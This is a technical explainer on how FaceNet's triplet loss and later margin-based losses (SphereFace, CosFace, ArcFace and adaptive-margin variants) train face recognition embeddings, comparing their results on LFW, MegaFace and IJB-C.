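# FaceNet, triplet loss and margin-based losses for face recognition

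## How does FaceNet learn to compare faces?

FaceNet (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) is a face recognition system from Google. It uses a neural network trained to turn a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how alike the faces are. Photos of the same person should be close together, and photos of different people should be farther apart.

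Most face recognition tasks rely on measuring these distances. Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, which they are judged to do if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. Identification means finding whom an image shows by looking for the nearest face in a gallery of stored ones. Clustering means sorting unlabeled photos into one group per person. In nearly all of these uses, the people in the photos were not in the training data. Researchers call this open-set recognition, and a network that can only name the people it was trained on isn't much help with it.

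A lower threshold rejects more pairs of different people, but also more pairs of the same person. Two rates describe this trade-off. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly calls a match. The true accept rate (TAR), which the FaceNet paper calls the "validation rate", is the share of same-person pairs that it correctly calls a match. A TAR means little without the FAR, since a system that calls every pair a match has a TAR of 100%.

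The standard benchmark at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of web photos of celebrities. Its verification test has 6,000 pairs of photos, and a system's score is the share of pairs it gets right.

The best systems before FaceNet got their embeddings indirectly, by training a classifier. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), from Facebook, trained one on 4.4 million photos of 4,030 people. The classifier had one output per training subject, so it couldn't identify anyone else, and the team instead used the values from an inner layer as a description of the face. Comparing two of these descriptions directly gave 95.92% accuracy on LFW. The headline figure of 97.35% required several networks and a second trained classifier. The system also used a 3D face model to turn each face toward the camera before processing it. Without any alignment, accuracy dropped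 to 87.9%.

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, reached 99.47% with a system called DeepID2+. It combined 25 networks, each working on a different region of the face, and a separate statistical model compared the results. A single network with the same kind of model reached 98.70%. Their training combined classification with a loss (the number that training tries to make small) on pairs of photos. The pair loss pulled two photos of one person together and pushed photos of two people away from each other until they were a fixed distance apart.

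Schroff and colleagues saw two problems with using a classifier's inner layer to compare faces. The layer might not work for new faces, and it usually holds thousands of numbers per face. They wanted to train the network directly on the distances between faces.

### The triplet loss

Learning distances from comparisons predates FaceNet. In *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons*, Schultz and Joachims trained on statements about text documents of the form "A is closer to B than A is to C". People can't assign an exact distance to two web pages, but a search engine's click records give some evidence about which of two pages is closer to a third.

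*Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul) added the version of the margin that FaceNet builds on. Its method chooses a few neighbours of the same class for each example and pulls them closer. It also adds a penalty whenever an example of another class is not at least one unit farther away than those neighbours. The neighbours stay fixed during training, so one class may end up as several separate clusters. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) points out that this is fine for nearest-neighbour classification but harmful when searching for a person. FaceNet therefore has no fixed neighbours, and any two photos of the same person can form a pair. It also uses a deep network, whereas the older methods only stretched and rotated the input data.

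The triplet loss takes three photos: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* (the same person as the anchor) and a negative *n* (somebody else). For one triplet it is

loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is the margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. The network's last step scales every embedding to length 1. All faces then lie on the surface of a sphere, and d runs from 0 (the same point) to 4 (opposite points). Without this constraint the network could meet any margin just by blowing up all the distances.

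Suppose that the anchor and the positive are 0.5 apart. What happens next depends on the negative:

| d(a,n) | 0.5 − d(a,n) + 0.2 | Loss | Kind of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | easy |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | semi-hard |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | hard |

At 0.9 the stranger's photo is already far enough away, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on the network. At 0.6 the stranger's photo is farther from the anchor than the matching photo is, but the gap is only half of the required 0.2. At 0.4 the stranger's photo is closer to the anchor than the matching photo is.

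The triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a person's photos need not all map to the same point, as long as photos of other people are farther away. FaceNet uses triplets mainly for this reason, rather than the pair loss in DeepID2+, which keeps pulling two photos of a person together until they coincide. Under the triplet loss, photos of someone from the front and in profile, or at 20 and at 50, can stay some distance apart.

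### Choosing the triplets

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of photos, so nobody can train on all of them. Most are also easy, so training on them would achieve little. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives the geometric reason. If points spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, almost any two of them lie close to √2 apart, which is a squared distance of 2. In the example above, a negative stops contributing to the loss once its squared distance passes 0.7. Nearly all strangers picked at random would be far beyond that, and the network would learn almost nothing from them.

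So the method has to look for useful triplets, a step called mining. FaceNet does it inside each batch of training photos:

1. Draw a batch of about 1,800 face images, with about 40 of each chosen person, and add some random other faces as extra negatives.
2. Run the batch through the network in its current state and measure the distances between the embeddings.
3. Take every pair of photos of the same person as anchor and positive. Forty photos give 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs, counting both orders.
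4. For each pair, pick a semi-hard negative, meaning one that is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than α.
5. Adjust the network to lower the loss on these triplets, and start again with a new batch.

The current network computes the distances, so the other people's faces in that narrow band become harder to tell apart as training goes on. This is also why the batch is large, since 1,800 faces give a fair chance of finding somebody in the band. Schroff and colleagues also considered using only the hardest positives. They had no side-by-side comparison, but in their experience using all the positive pairs was more stable and slightly faster at the start of training.

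FaceNet skips the hardest negatives, even though they are the network's worst mistakes, because the network can reduce its loss on them by mapping every face to the same point. Both distances in every triplet would then be zero, and the loss would be α, or 0.2. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, so its loss is always above 0.2. If training uses only hard negatives, collapsing all faces to one point therefore lowers the loss. Semi-hard negatives have losses between 0 and 0.2, so the collapse would raise the loss on them.

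The collapsed state is also hard to leave. With squared distances, the push between two points shrinks as they approach each other and vanishes when they meet, so the loss stays at 0.2. Wu and colleagues describe the same imbalance before collapse, when a distant positive pulls strongly but a very close negative pushes weakly, in a direction that is mostly noise.

Labelling errors are another problem. If a photo of Alice is labelled as Bob, it becomes a "negative" that looks exactly like her when compared with her other photos, and a "positive" that looks nothing like him when compared with Bob's. A search for the hardest examples in the whole training set will repeatedly select such photos, along with faces too blurred to recognise. Taigman and colleagues put the error rate of human labels in their Facebook data at about 3%. At that rate, a group of 40 photos would contain about one wrong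 face, which does little harm among 1,560 pairs but a lot if training selects the hardest examples.

Hermans and colleagues later observed the collapse in networks that recognise pedestrians by their whole bodies. They mined hard triplets from a large pool of images and tried several margins. With a margin of 0.2, the search score (mean average precision) was 61.4, compared with 41.7 for random triplets. With margins of 0.1 and 0.5, training got stuck and the scores were 16.6 and 32.0. Taking the hardest examples from small batches of 128 images worked at every margin they tried, with scores of about 64 or 65. The hardest of 128 images is usually only moderately hard for the full dataset, so this method comes close to FaceNet's, which applies a milder rule to a much larger batch.

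For faces, the exact mining rule may matter less than this suggests, at least if the network is already well trained. Li (2019), in *MassFace*, started with a network already trained as a classifier, which FaceNet did not, and continued training it with five mining methods. Accuracy on LFW ranged from 97.5% to 98.0%, and the hardest-example rule reached 97.9%.

### Training and size

Schroff and colleagues started from random weights and trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. This took 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six to twelve weeks, on a cluster of ordinary processors (CPUs). Progress slowed sharply after 500 hours, although further training still helped. Wu and colleagues think semi-hard mining is part of the reason, because after a while hardly any strangers are left in the band and the network has little left to learn from.

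The team tried two designs of convolutional network, the standard type for images. The larger had 140 million adjustable parameters and the smaller had 7.5 million, but both needed about 1.6 billion operations per image. On a test set of people outside the training data, at a FAR of 0.1%, their TARs were 87.9% and 89.4%, a difference within the margin of error. A tiny version that could process a face on a mobile phone in 30 milliseconds had a TAR of 51.9%. The amount of computation per image predicted accuracy much better than the number of parameters did.

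The length of the embedding had little effect on TAR, which was 86.8% with 64 dimensions, 87.9% with 128, 87.7% with 256 and 85.6% with 512, each give or take about two points. FaceNet uses 128 dimensions and can store each number in a single byte without losing accuracy, so a face takes up 128 bytes.

More data did help, up to a point. For this test they used a smaller network and gave each version 700 hours:

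| Training images | TAR |
|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 76.3% |
| 26 million | 85.1% |
| 52 million | 85.1% |
| 260 million | 86.2% |

Going from 2.6 to 26 million training images cut the share of missed matches from 23.7% to 14.9%, and another tenfold increase cut it by one more point. The paper describes the first step as a 60% cut in errors, but the figures in its own table give about 37%. Extra data might help larger networks more, as the authors say, but they didn't test that.

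TAR also fell as the images got smaller, from 84.5% for faces of 120 by 120 pixels to 79.5% at 80 by 80 and 37.8% at 40 by 40. The network had been trained on images of 220 by 220, and the authors expected that training on smaller faces would help.

### The result on LFW

FaceNet scored 98.87% on LFW using a fixed crop from the centre of each photo. Lining up the faces with a face detector first raised the score to 99.63%, a record at the time, and cut the mistakes from about 68 to about 22 out of 6,000 pairs. DeepID2+ had made about 32 mistakes, so there was already little room left to improve on LFW. Of FaceNet's remaining mistakes, 13 were false rejects, where the system failed to match two photos with the same name, and five of those were errors in LFW's labels.

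DeepFace scored 87.9% without alignment. FaceNet scored eleven percentage points higher with a similarly crude fixed crop, using one network and a plain distance threshold, although it was also trained on far more faces.

The threshold was 1.242 for nine of the ten parts of the test and 1.256 for the other. Because the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them measured from the centre of the sphere. Setting that equal to 1.242 gives cos θ = 0.379, or an angle of about 68 degrees. FaceNet therefore classifies two faces as the same person if their embeddings are less than about 68 degrees apart, while two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. This calculation treats 1.242 as a squared distance, which is how Schroff and colleagues define thresholds elsewhere in the paper. In the LFW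 passage they write only "L2-distance", and if they meant the plain distance, the angle would be about 77 degrees.

### Replacing the network without replacing the embeddings

Two networks trained separately will map the same face to unrelated points, so embeddings from an old model can't be compared with those from a new one. Anyone with a large store of embeddings would have to process every photo again after each upgrade, a problem the paper addresses in an appendix.

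To make a new model's embeddings comparable with an older model's, the authors trained what they call harmonic embeddings. They took a better network, gave it a new final layer, and trained it on triplets that mixed its own embeddings with those of the old network. For instance, an anchor from the new model might have a positive from the old one. They trained only the final layer at first, then the whole network. The new embeddings worked well among themselves. Matching new against old was less accurate than matching new against new, but more accurate than using the old model alone. The authors were somewhat surprised by how well this worked and presumed that there is a limit to how far a new model can improve while remaining compatible.

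### What the triplet loss contributed

FaceNet's central idea is its loss, but the paper states that it "did not directly compare to other losses". It argues that triplets suit faces better than pairs because they don't force all of a person's photos onto one point, but no experiment supports this. FaceNet differed from DeepID2+ in both its loss and its network, and it trained on several hundred times as many images, so the LFW score cannot show which of these made the difference. The paper's own test of data size shows that more data alone could add almost nine points of TAR, but the paper has no comparable figure for the loss.

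Wu and colleagues ran the missing comparison two years later, on photos of products from online shops. They measured how often the nearest image showed the same product. The pair loss (usually called contrastive loss) scored 30.1% with random pairs and 49.4% with semi-hard negatives, while the triplet loss scored 49.7% with semi-hard negatives. These results suggest that nearly all of the advantage came from the choice of examples rather than the formula. Under a third way of choosing examples, the gap was larger, with 53.4% for the triplet loss and 39.2% for the pair loss, but the researchers admit that they never found good settings for the pair loss there.

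Later work hasn't settled whether triplets work better than pairs for faces. Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, found that triplets did better on four datasets, but those contain handwritten digits, everyday objects, birds and cars, not faces. Such comparisons also need to be read with care. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that papers proposing new losses had greatly overstated their gains over the pair and triplet losses, largely because they reported very low accuracy for the older losses.

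Adding a triplet step to a face classifier may make it more accurate. In *Triplet Probabilistic Embedding for Face Verification and Clustering*, Sankaranarayanan, Alavi and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary classifier, then used a relative of the triplet loss to compress its inner layer from 512 numbers to 128. On a benchmark with more difficult poses and lighting than LFW, the share of missed matches at a FAR of 0.1% fell from 23.4% to 18.7%. Part of that gain may come from the data, because they used photos from the benchmark to train the triplet step but not the classifier.

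Li also tried triplets without the classifier. Training used CASIA-WebFace, a public set of about half a million photos, much smaller than Google's. The classifier alone scored 97.1% on LFW, and further training with triplets raised that to 98.0%. A network trained on triplets from the start, for the same number of steps, reached only 92.2%.

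## Why did margin-based classifiers replace triplets?

FaceNet dropped the classifier to train on distances directly, but within three years the best-known new methods had brought it back. SphereFace (2017), CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2018) all train a network to classify the people in the training data, but with a stricter loss that requires a face to match its own class better than any other class by a margin. CosFace and ArcFace are now the "de facto standard" in face and speaker recognition (Koutsianos, Mošner et al., *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, 2026).

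### The problems with triplets and plain classifiers

One complaint about triplets was that there are too many of them. CASIA-WebFace alone contains more than ten trillion. A classifier can go through the same data in about five billion comparisons, one between each photo and each of the 10,575 people in the set. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) objected to mining because it is slow, accuracy depends heavily on the details, and only the few selected examples affect the network. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) also found semi-hard mining difficult to do well.

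The standard classification loss, called the softmax loss, needs no mining, but it mainly pushes each photo onto the right side of the borders between training identities. Two photos of Alice can lie at opposite edges of her region, farther from each other than one of them is from a photo of Bob just across the border. The classifier labels all three correctly. But a system that has to recognise new people has no regions for them and must compare distances, which would match that photo of Alice with Bob's instead of her other one. Liu and colleagues write that, ideally, the largest distance between two photos of one person would be smaller than the smallest distance between photos of two different people.

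Centre loss, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2016, was an intermediate step. It keeps a centre for each person's embeddings and penalises each photo's distance from that centre, while the softmax loss keeps different people apart. Deng and colleagues say that updating the centres becomes difficult as the number of people grows. Pulling photos inward can also bring different people closer together. When Deng and colleagues added a similar penalty on angles, the average angle between a photo and the middle of its class fell from 50.5 degrees to 17.5, but the average angle between a class and the nearest other class also fell, from 59.2 degrees to 24.1.

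### From scores to angles

The newer methods don't need separate centres, because a classifier already has something similar. Its last layer holds one vector W_j for each person j in the training set. That person's score for a photo with embedding x is

score_j = W_j · x + b_j = |W_j| |x| cos θ_j + b_j

where θ_j is the angle between W_j and x, and b_j is a constant called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right person's probability. Training pulls each W_j toward the embeddings of person j and away from everyone else's, so it comes to serve as a class centre.

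Three changes leave only the angle:

1. Drop the bias. Liu and colleagues found that most biases in a trained network were near zero anyway.
2. Scale every class centre to length 1. They also found that people with more training photos tended to get longer vectors, which is no help in recognising anybody new.
3. Scale every embedding to length 1 and multiply it by a fixed number s. SphereFace skipped this step, but CosFace and ArcFace include it.

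Without the third change, the network could lower its loss on a correctly classified photo just by making the embedding longer, as Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) explain in *SphereFace Revived*. This is the same kind of loophole as in FaceNet. In *CosFace*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained their system both ways, and accuracy on pairs of YouTube videos was 96.1% with the change and 93.1% without it.

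The score is now s·cos θ_j, and for a photo of person y the loss is

loss = −ln( e^(s·cos θ_y) / Σ_j e^(s·cos θ_j) )

The scale s has to be large because a cosine can't exceed 1. If s were 1 and a photo lay exactly on its class centre, at right angles to the other 10,574 centres, the right person's probability would be only e/(e + 10,574), or about 0.03%. The loss would be high, and training would keep adjusting for photos that can't get any better. Wang and colleagues show that to give the right person probability P among C people, s must be at least roughly ln((C − 1)P/(1 − P)), even with every photo on its centre and the centres as far apart as possible. For P = 99%, that is about 14 with 10,575 people and 18 with a million. CosFace and ArcFace both use 64.

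These changes alone didn't help in ArcFace's tests. On pairs of frontal and profile photos, accuracy fell from 94.4% with the plain softmax loss to 89.8% with the normalised one. Adding ArcFace's margin raised it to 95.6%.

### Three ways to add a margin

All three methods lower the correct person's score and leave the other scores unchanged, so the network has to learn a smaller angle to compensate.

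SphereFace replaces cos θ with cos(mθ). With m = 4, a face counts as correct only if the angle to its own centre is less than a quarter of the angle to any other. Liu and colleagues chose 4 after estimating that, to meet their ideal, m must be at least 2 + √3 (about 3.73) for two classes, and at least 3 for more classes with evenly spaced centres. They needed a whole number because they used a multiple-angle formula to calculate cos(mθ) from cos θ without working out θ.

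But cos(4θ) falls only until θ reaches 45 degrees and then rises again, which would give worse matches better scores. SphereFace therefore uses a piecewise function that keeps falling:

ψ(θ) = (−1)^k cos(mθ) − 2k, for θ between kπ/m and (k+1)π/m

Here k numbers the pieces from 0 to m − 1. At 60 degrees the function equals −1.5, where the cosine is 0.5. At 90 degrees, roughly where an untrained network starts, it equals −3 instead of 0. Such a steep penalty made training unstable, so Liu and colleagues mixed in the ordinary softmax score:

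(λ cos θ + ψ(θ)) / (1 + λ)

They started with a very large λ and lowered it to 5 in most of their face experiments. At 5, the ordinary cosine still had five-sixths of the weight. At 60 degrees the mixture equals 0.167, which is the cosine of about 80 degrees, so the angle was effectively multiplied by 1.3 instead of 4. The 2021 paper puts the effective m at about 1.4.

Later versions calculate the angle directly, which allows any m above 1. Deng and colleagues trained with m = 1.35 without trouble. The 2021 paper introduced two versions of SphereFace-R. The first caps mθ at 180 degrees, while the second leaves the correct identity's score alone and raises all the others to cos(θ/m). Both treat the size of the margin as a constant when computing gradients. On a measure of accuracy at very low FARs, this raised the first version's score from 28.8% to 60.5% and the second's from 36.6% to 62.7%.

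CosFace, from Tencent, uses cos θ − m. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the shape of the curve, so CosFace needs no piecewise function and doesn't have to be combined with the ordinary softmax loss. Wang and colleagues tried values of m from 0 to 0.45. Accuracy improved up to 0.35, the value they adopted, and the network failed to converge above 0.45. They also pointed out that SphereFace's margin shrinks with the angles, so people who look alike get the smallest margin.

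ArcFace uses cos(θ + m), with m = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. On a sphere of radius 1, an angle in radians equals the length of the arc between two points, so this margin is a fixed distance along the surface. The table shows how close a face has to be to its own centre to score higher for that centre than for another at a given angle.

| Method | Other centre at 90° | At 70° | At 50° |
|---|---|---|---|
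| No margin | 90° | 70° | 50° |
| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | 67° | 52° | 37° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 70° | 46° | 7° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 61° | 41° | 21° |

As the other centre moves closer, SphereFace's margin shrinks from 23 to 13 degrees and CosFace's grows from about 20 to 43, while ArcFace's stays at 29. ArcFace's curve turns upward again when θ + m passes 180 degrees, but few faces reach that point. Deng and colleagues saw the angles start around 90 degrees and end around 30. The exact value of m isn't critical, since accuracy on their three test sets varied by less than 0.25 points for margins between 0.4 and 0.55.

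They also combined the three margins in one formula:

cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃

SphereFace changes only m₁, ArcFace only m₂ and CosFace only m₃. The tested mixtures did no better than ArcFace alone, and Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that the margins perform similarly after tuning. These results give little reason to think that ArcFace's constant arc matters much in practice.

### What the margin does to training

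Take a photo that is 60 degrees from its own class centre and 70 degrees from the only other one, with s = 64.

| Method | Score for the right person | Score for the other person | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 64 × 0.5 = 32 | 21.9 | 0.00004 |
| CosFace | 64 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 9.6 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| ArcFace | 64 × cos 88.6° = 1.5 | 21.9 | 20.4 |

Without a margin, the loss is practically zero, so the network learns almost nothing more from this photo, even though it is still 60 degrees from the person's centre. Two photos of this person that far from the centre, on opposite sides, would be 120 degrees apart, too far for any useful threshold to match them. With a margin, the loss stays high until the photo is within about 46 degrees of the centre (CosFace) or 41 degrees (ArcFace), if the other centre stays where it is.

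ArcFace's loss is higher than CosFace's, but its gradient is only about 15% larger. At losses this high, the gradient depends on the slope of the score, which is 64 × sin 60° = 55 for CosFace and 64 × sin 88.6° = 64 for ArcFace.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect on networks trained on CASIA-WebFace. The first column gives the average angle between a photo and the centre of its class, and the second gives the average angle between a class and its nearest neighbour.

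| Loss | Photo to own class | Class to nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 50.5° | 59.2° |
| Triplet, using angles | 41.2° | 50.2° |
| ArcFace | 38.5° | 65.8° |

The triplet loss grouped each person's photos almost as tightly as ArcFace did, but it separated different people less than even the softmax loss without a margin did. This may be because each triplet includes only one photo of a different person, whereas the classifier compares each photo with every class centre at every step.

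### The cost of one centre per person

The classifier needs a centre for everyone in the training set. During training, a million centres of 512 numbers each take up about 2 gigabytes of memory, and the scores for a batch of 512 photos take up another 2. With FaceNet's 8 million people, the centres alone would need about 16 gigabytes. The triplet loss doesn't need this memory because it uses neither centres nor scores. Recognition with the classifier is no slower, since only the network that produces the embeddings is kept after training.

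ArcFace's solution is to split the centres across several graphics processors (GPUs). With a million people and eight GPUs, each GPU holds 125,000 centres and handles one-eighth of the photos in the batch:

1. Each GPU computes the embeddings for its own photos.
2. The GPUs share these embeddings, which come to only 1 megabyte for the whole batch.
3. Each GPU calculates the scores of all 512 photos against its own centres.
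4. Each GPU works out the adjustments to its own centres, and the GPUs add up their contributions to the adjustments for the embeddings.

The large tables of centres and scores never have to move between GPUs, and the result is exact. This method processed 800 photos a second on eight gaming cards with 11 gigabytes of memory each. A later method, PartialFC, saves more memory and computation by comparing each photo with only a sample of the wrong centres.

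### Margins that depend on image quality

A fixed margin makes the same demand of a sharp portrait as of a blurred face that nobody could recognise. MagFace (2021) and AdaFace (2022) adjust the margin for each photo, using the length of the embedding before normalisation, which tends to be greater for clearer images. MagFace gives longer embeddings a larger angular margin. AdaFace's score is

cos(θ − mz) − (m + mz)

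where z is the embedding's length, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. At z = −1 the formula is ArcFace's, and at z = 0 it is CosFace's. At z = 1 it becomes cos(θ − m) − 2m. While the loss is high, a clear photo more than 90 degrees from its centre then pulls harder than a poor one at the same angle, so training puts less effort into faces that may be unrecognisable.

*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, April 2026) keeps this formula but replaces z with a weighted average of z and a "certainty ratio", which is the cosine of the angle to the right centre divided by the cosine of the angle to the nearest wrong one. It helps mainly on poor images. On TinyFace, a benchmark of very small faces, it ranked the right person first in 73.3% of searches, compared with 72.0% for AdaFace and 71.1% for ArcFace. But the team also trained FunFace on photos altered in more ways, for instance by adding noise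 or covering part of the face. With the same alterations, AdaFace reached 73.0%, so the new margin itself added only about 0.3 points. FunFace's loss also took about 38 times as long to compute as ArcFace's.

*Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, September 2026) applies a margin to the scores of both the right person and the wrong people. Its method, DQM-Face, scores the right person with cos(θ + m₁), where m₁ ranges from 0.35 for the worst images to 0.8 for the best. It estimates image quality by averaging the embedding's length with a score from a small added network. It scores the wrong people with cos(θ − m₂), which raises their scores and so pushes the photo farther from their centres. The second margin, m₂, grows from 0.05 to 0.15 during training. Fixing it at 0.2 from the start badly reduced accuracy.

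The gain of these methods over a fixed margin depends on whose fixed-margin results they are compared with. The table shows the TAR at a FAR of 0.01% on IJB-C, a benchmark of photos and video frames with 15.6 million different-person comparisons. All the systems trained on the same 5.8 million photos.

| Method | Babnik and colleagues | Belabbaci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
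| CosFace | 96.4% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| ArcFace | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| MagFace | 96.0% | 96.0% | – |
| AdaFace | 96.9% | – | – |
| FunFace | 96.8% | – | – |
| DQM-Face | – | 96.5% | – |

DQM-Face beats ArcFace by 0.8 points in its own paper, but the CosFace model that Liu and colleagues trained in 2021 does slightly better than DQM-Face. At a FAR of 0.001%, DQM-Face leads ArcFace by 2.1 points according to its own paper's figures and by 0.3 according to the 2021 figures. Liu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each photo and its mirror image, which may explain part of the difference. So the gain from an adaptive margin on good and mixed images is no larger than the disagreement between papers about how well a fixed margin performs.

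### Replacing the softmax

In June 2026 Koutsianos and colleagues proposed a more basic change, replacing softmax itself. Softmax gives every class some probability, however small, so with 2 million people in the training set every photo slightly shifts all 2 million class centres. Their loss, Q-Margin, uses a function from a family called α-divergences that gives a probability of exactly zero to any class whose score is below a cutoff. In their experiments no more than about 0.4% of the classes stayed above zero, so they can calculate the cutoff from the top 5% of scores and still get an exact result.

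Q-Margin also moves the margin out of the cosine and into a prior weight for each class, which is 1 for the wrong people and e^(−sm) for the right one. With s = 32 and m = 0.2, the right person's weight is about 1/600, so the network has to produce a higher score to overcome it. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax and the loss becomes CosFace, because multiplying e^(s·cos θ) by e^(−sm) is the same as subtracting m from the cosine.

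Koutsianos and colleagues trained Q-Margin on 42 million photos and compared it with CosFace and ArcFace under the same training recipe. Q-Margin did better than both at low FARs, the range that matters most for high-security uses. Because training took so much compute, they ran most settings once and only their main one with three random seeds.

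## How much of the benchmark progress came from the loss?

Between 2014 and 2018, the losses, networks, training data and tests all changed, so a record score is weak evidence about the loss used. Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the loss, or that change the data while keeping the loss fixed.

### LFW and MegaFace

LFW has 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, collected in 2007 by running a face detector on Yahoo News photos. In half of the 6,000 test pairs, both photos show the same person. By 2015 there was almost no room left to improve on it. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) counted 11 methods that had passed 99% in the previous year, the best at 99.77%. It put the highest possible score at 99.9%, because five pairs have wrong labels. ArcFace later made about 10 mistakes (99.83%), compared with FaceNet's 22.

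Gaps this small can be due to chance. A system with a true accuracy of 99.5% would usually score between about 99.3% and 99.7% on a random sample of 6,000 pairs. LFW is also too small to measure very low false accept rates, because a single false match among its 3,000 different-person pairs gives a rate of 0.03%.

MegaFace, a benchmark from the University of Washington, has systems search a gallery for a person instead of comparing pairs of faces. The gallery holds up to a million distractors, which are faces of people nobody is searching for. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues took them from a public collection of Flickr photos. To get as many different people as possible, they took one photo from each of half a million users before taking a second from anyone, and assumed the faces in a group photo belonged to different people. They ended up with 1,027,060 photos of about 690,000 people.

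The test uses 50 photos of each of 80 celebrities. It adds one photo of a celebrity to the distractors and searches for it with each of the other 49, then repeats this for every other photo, for a total of 196,000 searches. The score, called rank-1 accuracy, is the share of searches in which the right photo comes first.

Systems that scored above 95% on LFW, which is about as hard as a search among 10 distractors, scored between roughly 35% and 75% when searching among a million. A newer version of FaceNet, trained on more than 500 million photos, scored 70.49%, while NTechLAB's system, trained on 18 million, scored 73.30%. In a second set of searches, for people photographed at very different ages, FaceNet scored 74.59%, NTechLAB 52.71% and every other system below 30%. The researchers suggest that training photos may partly explain this, since celebrity collections cover fewer ages.

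### False matches in a large gallery

The more strangers a gallery contains, the more likely it is that one of them resembles the person in the search photo more closely than the right match does. If a system uses a threshold, the average number of false matches per search is the size of the gallery times the FAR. In a gallery of a million, a FAR of 1% gives about 10,000 false matches per search. A FAR of 0.1%, the setting at which the FaceNet paper reports most of its results, gives about 1,000, and a FAR of one in a million gives about one.

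Even an average of one is a lot. The chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is

1 − (1 − FAR)^N

which is about 63% when N is a million and the FAR is one in a million. To raise a false alarm in only one search out of 100, the system would need a FAR of about one in 100 million.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition algorithms, uses the same formula in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. It cautions that false matches don't necessarily grow in this way for some algorithms, which adjust each score to the rest of the gallery or search an index instead of comparing the new face with every stored one.

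### Changing only the loss

Wang and colleagues compared CosFace with older losses on MegaFace. Every row below uses a 64-layer network and the 0.49 million photos of CASIA-WebFace.

| Loss | LFW | MegaFace rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.88% | 54.85% |
| Triplet | 98.70% | 64.79% |
| Softmax + pair loss | 98.78% | 65.21% |
| Softmax + centre loss | 99.05% | 65.49% |
| SphereFace | 99.42% | 72.72% |
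| SphereFace, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 99.32% | 75.42% |
| CosFace | 99.33% | 77.11% |

On MegaFace, CosFace scores 22 points higher than softmax and 12 points higher than triplet loss. On LFW, it is slightly behind SphereFace, by about five pairs. Scaling the embeddings accounts for more than half of CosFace's lead over SphereFace on MegaFace, and the different margin adds only 1.7 points.

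CosFace also beat FaceNet's 70.49% with about a thousandth of the training photos. The networks were different, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement, but FaceNet's extra data didn't make up for its other weaknesses.

The softmax and triplet figures come from the SphereFace paper, whose network and settings Wang and colleagues copied. So each older loss got only as much tuning as the developers of a rival method gave it. ArcFace's authors ran their own comparison, also on CASIA-WebFace, and triplets came out below plain softmax:

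| Loss | LFW | Frontal and profile photos | Photos at different ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
| Triplet | 98.98% | 91.90% | 89.98% |
| CosFace | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |

Softmax and triplets differ by only six pairs on LFW, but triplets are more than two points behind on the other two tests. ArcFace used a 50-layer network of a different design from that of Wang and colleagues, and measured the triplet loss in angles. It also tested a single image of each face, whereas Wang and colleagues combined each photo with its mirror image.

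Triplets did a little better on LFW here than in the first table (98.98% against 98.70%). Plain softmax improved much more, from about 127 mistakes to 55. So the two papers' results differ mainly in how good an ordinary classifier can be. ArcFace didn't test triplets on MegaFace, so we don't know whether softmax would also have beaten them in a large gallery.

Even compared with this stronger softmax, ArcFace's margin cut errors by about half on LFW, a fifth on profile photos and over a third on photos taken at different ages.

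### Data, networks and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues also trained CosFace on 5 million photos, some from a private collection, of more than 90,000 people. Its MegaFace score rose from 77.11% to 82.72%. Ten times the data added 5.6 points, which looks small next to the 22 points from changing the loss.

But ArcFace checked MegaFace by hand and found many wrong labels. If one of a celebrity's 50 photos shows somebody else, 49 searches have that photo as their target and another 49 use it as the query, so an error in 2% of the photos spoils 4% of the searches for that person. The system is also marked wrong when it matches a distractor that happens to show the celebrity.

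The team corrected both the celebrity photos and the distractors, and scored its models again:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 0.49 million photos, 50 layers | 77.50% | 91.75% |
| ArcFace, 5.8 million photos, 100 layers | 81.03% | 98.35% |
| CosFace, 5.8 million photos, 100 layers | 80.56% | 97.91% |

More data and a deeper network removed four-fifths of ArcFace's failed searches when measured on the corrected labels, but only about a sixth on the original labels, because labeling errors hid most of the improvement.

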